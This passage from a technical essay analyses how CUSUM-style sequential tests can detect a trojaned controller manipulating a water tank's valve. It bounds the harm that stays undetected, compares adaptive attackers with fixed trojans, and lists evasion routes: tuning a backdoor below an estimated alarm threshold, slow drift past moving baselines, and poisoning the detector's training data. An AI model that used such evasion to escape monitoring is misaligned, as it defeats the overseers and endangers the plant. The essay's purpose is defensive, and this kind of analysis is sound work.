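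$$\gamma = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{h} - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the mean time between false alarms. When $h$ is large, the delay is close to the familiar $h/I$, since $I = \mu^2/2$. But if $\mu$ shrinks while $\gamma$ stays the same, $h$ must shrink too, and both expressions in brackets approach $h^2/2$. The delay then approaches $\gamma$, which means that the alarm comes hardly sooner than a false alarm would have come anyway. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove the same behaviour for separate readings with Gaussian or exponential distributions.

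A weak effect also does less harm per reading. If the total harm is the shift multiplied by the delay, Ramtin and colleagues show that its maximum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. From the two formulas, this maximum is about $0.77\sqrt{\gamma}$, in standard deviations added up over the readings. The CUSUM in the analysis is already designed for the true shift, so better tuning can't reduce this maximum.

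For the tank, allowing one false alarm every 30 days means $\gamma = 259{,}200$ readings, and the maximum is about 390 standard deviations. With a reference error of 5 valve points, that is almost 2 metres of water. Reducing the error to 2 points lowers the maximum to 78 centimetres. Allowing only one false alarm every ten years multiplies either figure by 11.

In practice, the level switch would stop the overflow long before then, and a reference that reacts to the level would expose the trojan. The $\sqrt{\gamma}$ law matters more for harm that builds up without moving any measurement towards a limit, such as wasted chemicals or energy. An owner who worries mainly about such losses should accept more frequent false alarms than one who worries about sudden damage, or run a separate test for each kind of harm.

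The threshold can also vary with the danger. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) computes thresholds against an attacker who targets sensors and starts when the attack would do the most damage before detection. In its example, damage depends on demand, and the best threshold is lower when demand is high. If the penalty for each threshold change is large enough, a fixed threshold is best. The tank is in most danger at night, when low demand lets the water rise fastest, so its threshold should be lower then.

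### The least evidence that a given loss leaves behind

A defender can also ask how hard a given amount of harm would be to detect. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study an attacker who alters a controller's commands on their way to the plant. The controller's owner sees the plant's state and the original commands but not the altered ones.

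Russo and Proutiere measure detectability by the information rate $I$. They show that the owner can choose a loss of performance and compute the smallest information rate at which any manipulation could cause it. The calculation is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The owner can repeat it for different losses to see which kinds of harm would be hard to detect, and for different controllers to see which of them would let an attacker do less harm before being detected.

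The exact problem is difficult, so the linear program minimises an upper bound on $I$. The true minimum may be lower than the computed one, so the worst manipulation may be harder to detect than calculated. The result is an estimate that an owner can't rely on as a guarantee.

One simulation modelled inventory control, where a controller orders stock to meet uncertain demand. The least detectable manipulation and one limited only in how far it could change each order caused a similar loss of performance, but the CUSUM took roughly three times as long to detect the first. The size limit on each change is therefore a poor guide to how detectable a manipulation is. For linear plants, a manipulation with a random component can provably combine harm and low detectability better than any deterministic one. A detector that has passed tests with constant offsets may therefore do worse against irregular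 changes.

Part of this result applies to trojans. It assumes a clean controller, so the evidence comes only from the plant's response, whereas with a trojan the evidence is in the commands. A given amount of harm still produces a minimum amount of evidence, but the owner has to calculate that minimum from the difference between the trojan's commands and the reference's. A monitor that sees the true commands and has an accurate reference has at least as much evidence as one that sees only their effects. The factor of three comes from one inventory problem and is not an estimate for a valve.

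At the tank, the calculation is short. To raise the level by a metre in $n$ readings, the trojan must add a total of 1,000 points of opening. If it adds $\Delta_i$ points at reading $i$ and the reference's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected evidence is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i^2}{2 \times 5^2} \ \ge\ \frac{1{,}000^2}{50\,n} = \frac{20{,}000}{n}$$

This reaches the threshold of 12.5 when $n$ is 1,600, which is about four and a half hours. On average, a test designed for the right shift would detect any trojan that takes less time than that to fill the tank. The ordinary CUSUM designed for a 5-point shift guarantees this only for trojans that fill the tank in less than an hour, so adding tests for smaller shifts is worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that the reference has no lasting errors. The evenly spread offset in the four-and-a-half-hour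 case is only 0.6 points, and few references are that accurate.

### Adaptive adversaries and fixed trojans

The adversaries in these analyses know more than a trojan normally would. Murguia and Ruths's attacker needs the CUSUM's current value, which the monitor does not send over the network. Reconstructing it would require every reading since the sum last started from zero, which Murguia and Ruths consider a security advantage of CUSUM over single-reading tests. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) lists similar requirements for an attack on a power grid: access to the measurements and state estimates, and knowledge of the detector's threshold, drift allowance and previous sum.

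A trojan is fixed when training ends. The owner may set the threshold months later from the plant's own records, and the trojan cannot adapt if the owner lowers it or replaces the reference. The trojan also cannot respond to the reference's random errors. An adversary who sees the CUSUM can hold back whenever noise has already pushed the sum up, but a trojan that adds a constant offset keeps adding it.

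If a trojan opens the tank's valve 2.5 points too far, the CUSUM designed for a 5-point shift has no tendency to rise or fall. Random errors alone then carry it over the threshold after about half an hour on average, while the tank takes 67 minutes to overflow. An adversary who could offset those errors might cause the same overflow without any alarm. But the fixed trojan has to be only slightly weaker to escape, because at about 2 points the average time to an alarm is already longer than the time to an overflow.

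A trojan designer who expects a particular detector can build the trojan to stay below its alarm threshold. An estimate of the threshold is enough, because leaving a margin for error sacrifices only some of the effect. The monitor's settings may be easy to guess if they follow common practice, and someone who works for the owner or the monitor's supplier may know them. If the monitor uses a moving baseline, a sufficiently slow change can escape detection without any knowledge of the threshold.

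No experiment shows how well a trojan designed this way would do against a sequential test on a plant. Yu and colleagues leave the study of attackers who minimise behavioural drift to future work, and the adaptive attackers in the other studies falsify sensor or actuator signals.

Until such tests exist, an owner can calculate the limit on undetected harm for an adversary with full knowledge, since a trojan that knows less can do no more harm. It still makes sense to choose the monitor's settings after the controller is delivered and keep them from its supplier, but a plant should not depend on their secrecy. If the calculated limit is too high, a more accurate reference lowers it without causing more false alarms, and an interlock can cap any harm that can be measured. None of these limits holds if the attacker has poisoned the data used to fit the detector, because the detector may then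 accept the trojan's commands as normal.
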